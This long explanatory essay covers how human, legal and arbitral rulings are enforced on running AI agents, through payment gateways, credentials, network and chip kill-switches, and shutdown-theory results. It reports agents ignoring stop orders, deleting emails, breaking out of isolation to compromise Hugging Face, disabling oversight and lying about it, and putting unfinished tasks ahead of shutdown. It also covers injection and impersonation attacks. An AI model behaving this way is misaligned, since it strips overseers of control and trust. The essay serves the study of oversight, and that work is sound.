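# Enforcing human and external rulings on running autonomous systems

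## What makes a ruling binding on a running system

Enforcing a ruling on an autonomous system means making an outside decision prevail over the action the system has chosen, while the system is still running. A *ruling* is a decision by a person or body outside the system, such as a manager, court, regulator or private tribunal, about what the system must do or stop doing. Many autonomous systems today are AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks through software tools with little human supervision. A system's *internal arbitration* is the procedure by which it chooses, under its own rules, among competing goals, modules or proposed actions. An *override* replaces the system's own choice with a ruling, by halting, limiting, redirecting or reversing that choice. An *arbitral award* is the decision of a private tribunal that the parties to a dispute agreed to accept, and is unrelated to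 internal arbitration despite the similar name.

Overriding a running system requires both *stop capacity*, the technical ability to interrupt it, and *stop authority*, the legal or organisational right to order the interruption. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) similarly distinguishes technical affordances from interruption authority, and argues that with AI agents, different parties often hold the two. European Union law requires stop capacity in high-risk AI systems, in the form of a "stop" button or similar procedure. The US government asserted stop authority in June 2026 when it issued a directive, after which the AI developer Anthropic withdrew two of its models.

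### The model and the program around it

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding software turns the model's outputs into actions. Perez explains that when a user asks a model to send an email, the model only outputs a request, and the email is sent only if the program that holds the mail account executes that request. The program can do this because it has a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that lets it use an account or service.

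A model can write that it refuses to stop, and the refusal has no effect until the program that executes the model's output acts on it. An ordinary program will act on it, because it is designed to. But the program is conventional software, so someone can halt it by revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection.

An *enforcement point* is a place where such a measure can block an action before it takes effect. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes one, a "capability gate" between the agent and the outside world. When the agent requests to use a tool, the gate looks up which capability the request involves and checks a fixed policy to see whether it must ask a human first. It logs every call, including those it lets through without asking.

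### A payment that must not go out

A company runs a purchasing agent that orders and pays for materials. A supplier sends a $50,000 invoice due in 30 days, with a 2 per cent discount for payment within ten. On the tenth day, the agent scores two actions by their value in dollars. Paying now scores 1,000 because it earns the discount. Waiting scores about 134, the interest at 5 per cent a year from keeping $49,000 for another twenty days. Paying now scores higher, so the agent prepares the payment.

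The finance officer has meanwhile learned that half the goods never arrived. She rules that the company must not pay.

Her decision has no effect until the payment gateway, the program that all the company's payments must go through, enforces it. She enters the decision in a control panel, which checks that the entry came from her and passes it to the gateway. The gateway then adds the supplier to a blocked list. When the agent's payment request arrives a moment later, the gateway refuses it and records the refusal. That evening a bookkeeper compares the gateway's log with the bank statement and finds no payment. The gateway has stopped the payment without changing the agent's calculation, which still gives "pay now" a score of 1,000.

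In a variant of the case, the company bought the goods for a joint project, its partner calls the invoice inflated, and their contract sends disputes to arbitration. The partner asks the tribunal to freeze the payment until it has heard the case. Article 17 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national arbitration statutes, provides for such interim measures. In the wording quoted in the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Hong Kong Vis East Moot Annual Lecture* (2019), the tribunal "orders a party" to maintain the status quo or to refrain from an action. That party is the company, since the agent is only software it runs. The order therefore has to pass from the tribunal to the company's lawyers and then to the finance officer, who does what she did before, and the agent will pay the invoice if any of them is away.

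A court can intervene at a few more points. Under New York's rules on bank transfers, set out in the New York State Senate's *Injunction or Restraining Order With Respect to Funds Transfer* (2014), it may restrain the payer from issuing the payment order, the payer's bank from executing it, the payee's bank from releasing the money, or the payee from withdrawing it. It may not otherwise interfere with the transfer, so a judge cannot stop a payment while it is between the two banks.

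### What has to hold for the ruling to take effect

The officer's ruling worked because she had authority to make it, it reached a point that controls the payment, the panel verified its origin, it outranked the agent's choice, it came in time, and someone could check the result. If any of these conditions had been missing, the company would either have paid the supplier or been unable to be sure that it had not.

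A binding ruling first requires authority, meaning the right to make the decision. The warehouse clerk who counted the missing boxes knows most about the problem but may have no right to freeze an invoice. The bookkeeper has stop capacity, through the bank password, but no right to use it. Adding a gate that holds requests for approval does not give anyone that right. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested a human-override gate on agents that act in physical settings. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and every such request went ahead when the gate was removed. However, the experimenters drew the approvals at random, so the result confirms that a gate can hold a request but leaves open whether anyone entitled to decide will be there, or will decide well.

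A command from the right person can also fail if it doesn't reach a point where it can be enforced. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. In a post quoted by PC Gamer (2026), she wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." According to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of messages despite her repeated attempts to stop it remotely. She ended it at an enforcement point, the Mac mini that hosted it.

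A model that merely reads a halt notice often keeps working. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and sent a halt notice after their first or second command. None of the 20 runs that received the notice at the end of a command's output acknowledged it. All 20 that received it as a message in the conversation did, but none of the 40 runs stopped. Those agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old models by now, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs on the same set-up, so the rates are a poor guide to any particular current model. A further comparison generalises better. When the surrounding program watched for the halt notice and ended the run itself, it stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23 per cent when the same task left stopping to the model.

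Verification guards against both false approvals and false stop orders. Without it, the supplier could write "finance has cleared this invoice" and get paid, or a rival could freeze the company's payments at will. Perez recounts a case in which an agent obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. Banking law already addresses this problem. Where a bank and its customer have agreed on a security procedure, the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* makes a cancellation effective only if it passes that procedure or the bank accepts it anyway. *Structured Authority Injection* (2026) proposes something similar for agents. The server accepts override commands only from a supervision interface with a trusted credential, and the agent can see the resulting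 records but cannot create, change or delete them.

Any fixed penalty for going against a ruling can be outweighed by a large enough saving. Suppose the company had no gateway and told the agent to count the officer's objection as a cost of 500. The score for "pay now" would drop from 1,000 to 500, still above the 134 for waiting, so the agent would pay. With a cost of 900 the agent would wait, but it would pay if the supplier offered 4 per cent off instead of 2. The designers can avoid this by giving the ruling *lexical priority*, meaning that no gain on a lower objective can compensate for any loss on a higher one, or the company can put the block at the gateway, where the score has no influence. An instruction in plain words is weaker than either, because it is, in Perez's phrase, "only another consideration the model weighs".

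A ruling also has to keep its rank as the system runs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reported that her agent lost the instruction to seek approval during context compaction, when the program condenses a long history so that the model can keep working. *Structured Authority Injection* counters this kind of loss by placing the list of active overrides at the start of every later prompt. This keeps the ruling in the prompt but does not by itself make the model follow it, so a company with $49,000 at stake would want the gateway as well.

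A ruling must also arrive in time. The New York rule lets a customer cancel a payment order only if the notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. An agent can use up that time in a second, even while it appears to be waiting for approval. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build the program around a model. Five of them, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, offer an approval step before an action. In all five, the pause held only the branch of work that had requested approval, while an action running in parallel in the same step went ahead. If the purchasing agent requests approval and issues the payment in parallel, the money has already left by the time the officer clicks "reject".

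When live models drove the frameworks, 215 of Khan's 1,200 runs leaked in this way. On more natural benchmark tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the flaw did not appear, though text planted in an agent's input could reliably trigger it. Khan's fix is an external gate that holds every action until the decision arrives. It works only if every action passes through it, and he leaves it to the company to verify that an approval came from the person it names.

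Last, someone must be able to find out what happened without relying on the agent's own status report. Khan observed runs that the framework showed as cancelled although a tool's action took effect afterwards, and Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when questioned. The bookkeeper in the example compares two records that the agent does not write, the gateway's log and the bank's statement. If she had only the agent's report, the company might in good faith wrongly tell the tribunal that it had complied.

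### Pausing, limiting, redirecting, stopping, reversing

A ruling such as "Do not pay this supplier" does not specify how much of the agent's activity must stop. The possible overrides differ in which activities they interrupt.

| Override | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Holds an action until someone decides | The payment waits while the officer checks the delivery |
| Limiting | Narrows what the agent may do and leaves it running | The agent keeps buying and paying, except from this supplier |
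| Redirecting | Puts another action in place of the chosen one | The agent asks the supplier for proof of delivery |
| Stopping | Ends the agent's activity | The company shuts the program down and revokes its bank credential |
| Reversing | Undoes an effect that has already occurred | The company gets its money back |

Companies partly choose among these when they decide where in the process to put a human. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around models, finds three common arrangements: the agent asks before each consequential action; it acts, and a person inspects the results before it commits them or continues; or it runs freely until a risk signal makes it halt and ask. A person who inspects a bank transfer after the money has gone can only ask about reversing it.

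Each kind can fail in a different way. When the officer lifts a pause, some frameworks restart the interrupted step from the beginning, and Khan saw actions from before the pause execute a second time. The company would then pay one supplier twice. A limit may be too narrow, so that an agent barred from paying the supplier pays the supplier's parent company instead. Stopping the agent altogether does more than the ruling requires, since other suppliers also go unpaid, and it does not recall instructions the agent has already sent. The bank will still make a payment that the agent scheduled yesterday for tomorrow. The company reaches a *safe state*, in which the halted system causes no further harm, only after someone has dealt with that payment too.

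Reversing an agent's action depends on other people. Under the Iowa Legislature's text of the same uniform payment rule, cancelling a payment order after the receiving bank has accepted it is generally ineffective unless that bank agrees. Controls on the agent cannot make the bank agree. In January 2026, NIST was still asking developers how far they had got with "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted actions by agents in general.

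### Where the binding force comes from

People disagree about what should make an agent's choice give way to a ruling. One view is that designers should build the agent to rank human rulings above its other objectives, so that it complies without being forced. Another relies on controls outside the agent's reach, such as gateways and credentials, which work regardless of what the agent prefers. A third view is that the ruling binds the people who run the system, and that it takes effect on the machine because the law can make them carry it out.

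## The view that a system should be built to rank human rulings first

The best argument for building an agent to rank human rulings first is that outside controls have gaps. A payment gateway blocks only the payments that pass through it. If the purchasing agent can also use a company card, or can email the supplier a promise to pay, someone has to think of that route beforehand and block it too. An agent that ranks the finance officer's ruling above its own score has no reason to look for another route, so it doesn't need a list of blocked ones. The argument gets stronger as agents become more capable, since capable agents find routes that their designers missed. Perez recounts that when OpenAI tested its models' cyber skills internally in July 2026, some 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of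 them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. Revoking a credential helps only if someone knows whose to revoke, and OpenAI, which had every right to stop the agents, did not trace the attack to them until four days later.

A system built only to do its task might not comply with human rulings by default. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that scores actions by how much coffee they deliver will score "let them switch me off" at zero and anything that keeps it running higher, even if it has no survival instinct. When decision theorists write that an agent "prefers" to keep running, they mean only that it ranks outcomes in which it keeps running above those in which it doesn't.

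Researchers dispute how much this argument proves. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about what most possible goals would favour, and concluded from them that agents tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals is weak evidence of how any particular agent will behave. The objection is sound, but designers still have to find a goal under which their particular agent accepts being stopped, and show that the agent has that goal.

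### Deferring because the human knows something

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes such a goal. In its model, a robot's only objective is to benefit the human it serves. The robot is considering one action and does not know whether the action would help or harm her, but she knows what it is worth to her. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer. If it defers, it tells her what it proposes and waits for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

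Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot defers to her and she never errs, she permits the action only when it is worth +10, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Disabling the off switch would therefore be a mistake by the robot's own objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

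People make mistakes, so suppose the human decides wrongly with the same probability *e* whether the action would turn out well or badly. She then blocks some good actions, which lowers the average payoff by 6*e*, and allows some bad ones, which lowers it by another 8*e*. Deferring to her yields 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off until *e* reaches about 0.43.

Now give the robot a much better idea of what she wants, so that it puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.98.

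| | Good outcome has probability 0.6 | Good outcome has probability 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | −2 | 9.4 |
| Switching itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Deferring to a faultless human | 6 | 9.8 |
| Deferring to a human who errs with probability *e* | 6 − 14*e* | 9.8 − 10.2*e* |
| Deferring stops paying once *e* exceeds | about 0.43 | about 0.04 |

A well-informed robot should bypass a human who is wrong one time in twenty. The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain of what its user wants, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that better models will also be more obedient.

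Treating *e* as constant is a simplification. In the paper's model of human error, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, so the human would hardly ever allow the −20 action. This makes little difference in the second case, where nearly all the loss comes from good actions that she blocks. Even if she never allowed a bad action, deferring to her would stop being worthwhile once she blocked more than about 4.1 per cent of the good ones.

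If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the human permits the action, given its true value, π′ is the slope of that curve, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she pressed the switch at random. The paper's example of a case where the second term wins is a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler a big red button.

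Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants makes worse choices, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that current training practice may make systems less likely to defer to people, in two ways. Developers of language models commonly show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. A person who finds the two answers incomparable must still pick one, and next time she may pick the other. Her choices then look like mistakes in the data, although she has made none. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that a system that makes point predictions, with no measure of its own uncertainty,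 never does best by deferring to someone who makes mistakes. In the example above, the data inflate *e*, and the training method removes the uncertainty that made deferring worthwhile.

The game is also simplified in that it has a single round and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that with other sources available, a robot might gain by disabling the switch, consulting those sources, and then deciding for itself. One remedy is to hard-code obedience, so that the robot always stops when someone presses the button. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which takes its title from the formal framework behind the game, finds that such a robot could still avoid being stopped. If it knows that the human sometimes presses the button by mistake, it can do better by avoiding situations in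 which she can press it.

### Keeping interruptions out of what a system learns

A system that learns from experience can learn to avoid interruption even though nobody taught it to. Imagine a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 10 for a delivery by a short route and 8 for one by a long route. A worker halts it on half of its short-route runs, and it gets no reward for those. If the robot averages its rewards, it values the short route at 5 and takes the long one from then on, in effect avoiding the worker.

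Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked on this problem in 2016, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition of safe interruptibility. An interruption replaces the agent's choice with that of a separate interruption policy. The probability of interruption starts below one, so that the agent can still learn, and rises towards one, so that the agent eventually always responds. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

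Whether an agent meets the definition depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, values a step by the best action available afterwards, even if the agent did something else. A forced halt therefore does not lower the value of the short route, which stays at 10. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, including any halt, and would arrive at 5. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as not safely interruptible in their standard form, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. Most reinforcement learning of language models today uses policy-gradient methods, so Q-learning's safe interruptibility does not automatically extend to those models.

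*Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the guarantee for Q-learning is also conditional, because it requires an added parameter in the learning rule to change slowly enough. The paper suggests instead that when someone presses the button, the program should move the agent into a simulation where it seems to keep working and collecting reward, so it has no loss to learn from. This works as long as the agent cannot tell the simulation from the world.

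Safe interruptibility covers a narrower problem than the off-switch game. It concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions, and it assumes that the interruption works. An agent that can plan ahead may work out that someone is about to stop it even if it has never been interrupted.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether an agent can at once shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise do its job competently. His theorems make precise why this is difficult. As Benavoli and colleagues summarize them, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the pressing, and an agent that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of those preferences.

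The reasoning uses ordinary assumptions about choice. Suppose the purchasing agent is indifferent between shutting down and buying steel at $900 a tonne, and also between shutting down and buying the same steel at $800. If its ranking is consistent, it must be indifferent between the two prices, which makes it useless as a buyer. So an agent that distinguishes between the prices has to rank shutdown above or below at least one of those purchases. If it can then change the odds that someone presses the button without giving anything up, it will do so in favour of the outcome it ranks higher. Thornley adds that an agent that plans over time may even give something up now to gain influence over the button later.

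One way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown is to compensate it, so that shutting down always gives it as much reward as continuing would have. Carey's examples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* show that a small difference in reward can still decide whether this works. If an agent expects a reward of 100 either way, it lets the human stop it when avoiding the button would lower its reward by 1, but avoids the button when doing so would raise its reward by 1. Another approach is to drop the assumption that the agent ranks every pair of outcomes. An agent that neither prefers one of shutting down and buying steel to the other nor is indifferent between them can still prefer cheaper steel to more expensive steel.

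*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes a different assumption, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, that the agent cares only about the results of trying to interfere with the button and not about whether it tried. The paper objects that the description of the situation omits whether anyone has asked the agent to shut down. If someone has, interfering is disobedience, and an agent that cares about respecting human wishes is unlikely to be indifferent to that. A defender of the theorems could answer that the agent may care very little about human wishes, but the paper argues that this is a much stronger assumption than that full alignment is hard to achieve.

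The paper seems right that the theorems do not show that every capable agent will resist. They give designers a specification instead. The agent must give weight to the order itself, in addition to the order's consequences for its task, and someone must decide how much.

### How much weight a stop command needs

Benavoli and colleagues argue that no fixed bonus is enough once an agent can take on more and more work. In their model, the agent's score is the value of its task plus a bonus for following the human's instruction about shutdown. For a single task, a finite bonus works if it exceeds the largest difference in value the task could make.

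Suppose an agent has a queue of jobs worth 400 each and a penalty of 1,000 for carrying on after a stop command. Stopping scores 0. With one job left, carrying on scores 400 − 1,000 = −600, and with two it scores −200, so the agent stops in both cases. With three it scores +200, so the agent carries on. If the designer raises the penalty to 10,000, the agent still carries on once the queue reaches 26 jobs. A long enough queue will outweigh any penalty she picks.

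An infinite bonus fails for a different reason, which is that every option that complies with the human's instruction scores infinity, so the agent can no longer rank a good job above a bad one. Benavoli and his co-authors think this is why it has been hard to design agents that are both useful and easy to shut down.

The proposed solution is lexical priority. The agent gives each option two scores, the first for compliance with the instruction about shutdown and the second for the value of the work. It compares the second scores only if the first are equal. After a stop command, stopping scores (1, 0) and finishing 26 jobs scores (0, 10,400), so the agent stops, as it would even if it could finish a million jobs. When the human wants the agent to keep working, every way of working scores 1 on compliance, so the agent chooses by the value of the work and stays useful. Shutting itself down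 would then score 0 on compliance, so it has no reason to do that.

Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to build in the compliance score and let the system learn only the value of the work. A system that learned both from people's choices could easily go wrong. If the data did not record whether the human wanted it to stop at the time, the system would learn to favour shutdown either always or never, depending on which was more common in the examples.

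Strict rankings have a known weakness when outcomes are uncertain. In the paper's example, a robot that ranks "do not kill" first might refuse to drive anywhere, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. The paper argues that "shut down when told" avoids most of this problem, because the instruction is clear and its consequences are manageable as long as the surrounding equipment can bring the system to a safe state. For example, the consequences are manageable when an autopilot disengages with a qualified pilot on board.

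That holds once a command has arrived, but until then the agent still faces uncertainty. Any slow tool call carries some tiny chance that the agent misses a stop command while it waits. An agent that compares chances of compliance first, and considers its work only to break ties, would give up any amount of work to cut that chance from one in a million to one in two million. For the agent to get anything done, its designer has to set a threshold below which it may ignore a risk, much as she had to choose a penalty before.

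A ranking also has no effect until someone gives an order. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt model the agent's decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself, and define a stricter standard called *shutdown instructability*. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) reports that one condition of this standard is that the agent's behavior ensures it is told to shut down whenever continuing would do more harm than good in expectation. A purchasing agent that would obey the finance officer instantly, but left the missing delivery out of its reports to her, would fail this condition because she would have no reason to give the order.

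### An agent that aims at its own shutdown

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an agent the primary objective of shutting itself down, which removes the need for an order. The agent does its work only if it fails to shut down. An agent of modest ability therefore works because it cannot reach the switch, while one capable enough to be dangerous can reach it and turns itself off.

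The design places one sandbox, or sealed computing environment, inside another. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it. A simple, fast off switch sits just outside it, and the outer sandbox, which surrounds both, is as strong as the designers can make it. If unrestricted web access is a worry, for example, the designers can set up a public web page that shuts the agent down when anyone visits it. An agent that gains the ability to open any page can then use that page to shut itself down.

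The appeal is that no human has to notice the danger. Conitzer observes that approaches based on obedience need people to judge correctly when a system should stop and then order it to, and that people may be tempted to keep the benefits of running it instead.

He also sketches a proof that developers who use the scheme will never build a dangerous agent. The proof needs four premises, which he calls "rather strong". First, for every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is enough to leave the inner sandbox. Second, developers test an agent between those two levels before they try anything stronger. Third, that agent leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch immediately. Fourth, developers then stop building stronger agents.

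The third premise is the weak one here because it assumes that the agent has the objective its designers meant to give it, which is the point in question. Conitzer describes how an agent previously trained to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had done its second task as well as possible, perhaps making major changes in the world on the way. The fourth premise depends on restraint from people who have just lost a valuable system and could get it back by strengthening the inner sandbox a little.

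Even if all four held, the scheme would react to the agent's abilities, not to anyone's decision, so it could not carry out a ruling such as "do not pay this supplier". Conitzer presents it as a failsafe to add to other methods, and it could serve as no more than that here.

### What trained models do

All these results describe an ideal agent that consistently pursues a known objective. Developers train language models on examples and feedback rather than writing objectives into them, and a model can appear to have the right objective in every test and behave differently elsewhere. A proof that an agent with lexical priority would stop is no evidence that training produces such an agent. Benavoli and colleagues leave the implementation of their ranking to future work, and Perez finds engineering progress on the problem of resistance but no robust solution.

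In controlled tests by Schlatter and colleagues, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. The tests involved 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced. Developers intend models to rank the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, above the user's message. Yet Benavoli and colleagues report that most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

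Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested more recent models on the simpler question of whether they stop when asked. They cut off recordings of agents working on software tasks partway, inserted a request to stop and let the model under test respond. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the program to check that the request carried the trusted operator's signature. Seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six versions of the request and ten positions for it gave 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions of real developers.

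Individual models differed widely from those averages. On Terminal-Bench 2, the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.3 per cent and Anthropic's Fable 5 in none. The low rates also depended on the signature check. In a smaller set of runs without it on the same benchmark, Fable 5 failed to comply in 23.0 per cent of trials, and Kimi K3's rate rose from 3.9 to 29.1 per cent. Some of these failures may reflect reasonable caution, since an agent that stops whenever anyone tells it to would also stop for an impostor.

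Doubt about the sender cannot explain all the failures, though. In the developers' sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the program had confirmed the signature. The most common stated reason there, given in about a quarter of the non-compliant responses, was that the task took priority. Some responses treated the order as a deadline. When told to stop because its token budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

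This looks more like a finite penalty than lexical priority. The models nearly always gave the command enough weight to stop, but sometimes the unfinished work outweighed it. The evidence for this reading is imperfect. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not establish what caused the behaviour. Also, in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses from the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which may just be a slip.

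An operator who watched only for explicit refusals would also have missed most of the failures in the runs without a signature check. In those runs, 77 per cent of non-compliant responses contained no refusal or postponement, and the agent went on with its task.

Broader tests of trained values give little reason to expect a model to keep complying when its other good behaviour fails. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in six categories, including corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction. Models that scored high in one category tended to score high in the others. If that pattern holds, a model that deceives its operator is also more likely than most to disregard her order, so its compliance is a poor backup when she most needs one.

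*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios that contained no harmful request and always offered a safe way to proceed. Risky behaviour was common across models, and instructions to behave safely did not reliably prevent it. But the scenarios were designed to elicit such behaviour, and the study counted acts such as deception and privacy violations. Resistance to shutdown was one of five motives the scenarios were built around, not the act being counted, so the results do not measure how often agents refuse to stop.

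None of these studies measures how often agents in ordinary use ignore a genuine order. Biyani and colleagues replayed recordings, and in the benchmark trials the models' commands were not executed. The rate in live use could be lower or higher than in these studies. If it were 1 per cent, a company that gave its agents 200 stop orders a year could expect them to ignore two, and it would need a way to stop the agents in those cases that did not depend on their compliance.

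## The view that enforcement must lie outside the system's control

Controls outside an agent can stop it even when it would not comply. A model's output does nothing until a program executes it, so whoever controls that program, or anything else the action depends on, can block the action.

Putting the gateway outside the model has practical advantages. The company can replace the model and keep the gateway. It can also test the gateway like other software, by sending a forbidden payment through it in every form anyone can think of, whereas it can only estimate a model's obedience from samples. The gateway also works just as well when an outsider has hijacked the agent, which can happen even to an agent that obeys from conviction, because it can be wrong about whom to obey. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that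 an instruction planted in a document fails if it calls for authority the agent lacks, however persuasive the text is.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* states the idea formally and proves that no request reaches a robot without passing two checks, one on whether the robot may use the capability at all and one on whether this particular use is within policy. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only through those checks, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. The hard part is making the assumption true. For example, it fails for a purchasing agent that also holds a company card, because the agent can use the card to buy things without going through the checks.

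### Where an action can be blocked

When the purchasing agent pays a supplier, the model's request goes first to the *orchestrating program*, which runs the model in a loop and passes on its requests. The request then goes through the tool gateway, and the payment needs a credential that the bank accepts and a network connection to the bank. The agent also needs a machine to run on, which the company usually rents through a cloud account, and the model needs chips. Each of these is a possible enforcement point.

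| Enforcement point | What it can block | Who controls it | How fast it works | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | One kind of call, such as payments to one supplier | The company, or a vendor that hosts the gateway | Before each call | The agent, its other tools and any route around the gateway |
| Orchestrating program | The agent's next step, or the whole run | The company or its software vendor | At the next step, or at once if someone kills the process | Calls already sent, and helper agents running elsewhere |
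| Credential | Everything that the credential opens | Whoever issues it, such as the bank | At the next check, or when the credential expires | The agent, and any other credentials it holds |
| Network | Connections to chosen addresses | The company's network staff or its hosting provider | In under a millisecond, once the rule is in place | Work on the local machine and connections still allowed |
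| Cloud account | The machines the agent runs on | The account holder and the cloud provider | Seconds to minutes after someone acts | Agents on other accounts, and orders that outsiders have already accepted |
| Chip (proposed) | All computation on that chip | Whoever would issue the chip's licence | When the current licence expires | Everything on other chips |

The network figure comes from Tallam, who puts identity checks at tens of milliseconds and fine-grained checks on data at up to several seconds. These times are for applying an existing rule. Turning the finance officer's decision into a rule takes longer because someone has to write it.

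The gateway can be the most precise of the six, but only if its rules cover what a call does and not just its name. Tallam gives the example of a support agent that needs approval for refunds above a certain amount but could reach the same result with several small credits, each below the limit. A rule would catch this if it covered every action that gives away money, not just the refund tool. The officer's ruling should likewise cover every way of transferring value to the supplier, including the company card. A network block works without rules about what each call does, but it cannot separate one supplier from another because all the payments go to the same bank.

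An override can only single out cases that its enforcement point can distinguish. The US directive of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The orchestrating program has a different weakness because it often runs on the same machine as the agent's tools. An agent that can run system commands there may be able to edit the program or start a second copy of it. The company can prevent this by running the program under an account whose files the agent cannot change, or by putting the stop control on a separate machine.

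Proposals for hardware off-switches would put enforcement in the chip. In a typical design, the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a short message signed with a secret key that the chip can verify. The issuer can stop the chip by withholding the next licence. Cutting the chip's network connection would not keep it running, because no stop signal has to arrive. The delay depends on the licence period. With a weekly licence, the chip could run for up to a week after the decision to stop it, while with an hourly one, a fault at the issuer would halt every chip within the hour. Such a switch could enforce an order to shut down a data centre, but not one such as "do not pay this supplier", because a chip has no information about suppliers. It would also have no effect on chips already sold without it.

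### Checking an action before it takes effect

Tallam's design separates deciding from enforcing. One component, the "reasoning plane", decides whether an action may go ahead. Four others enforce the decision: the network plane controls connections, the identity plane controls credentials, the endpoint plane controls the machine the action runs on, and the data plane controls access to records. If the policy requires a plane's confirmation and that plane cannot enforce its part of the decision, the action does not proceed.

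A single decision point is useful because separate checks can each approve a step in a harmful sequence. An agent may have permission both to read a confidential file and to send email, but it still should not send email after reading the file. Only a component that tracks the agent's earlier actions can detect such a sequence.

The reasoning plane can step in at seven points between the agent's plan and the final log entry. The fifth matters most here, because that is where the tool call leaves the system. Up to then the company can block the call cheaply. Afterwards someone has to undo its effects. At each point the reasoning plane can choose among six *interruption primitives*, which in the case of the disputed invoice would work as follows:

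- **Pause** suspends the payment until a condition holds, for example until a second check of the invoice has finished.
- **Escalate** sends the decision to the finance officer and waits for her answer.
- **Narrow** lets the agent carry on with fewer powers, so that it can order steel but not pay this supplier.
- **Modify** rewrites the action, for example by cutting the payment to the value of the goods that arrived.
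- **Defer** holds the payment until the warehouse confirms delivery, and makes a fresh decision if no confirmation comes by Friday.
- **Rollback** returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each effect it has already had.

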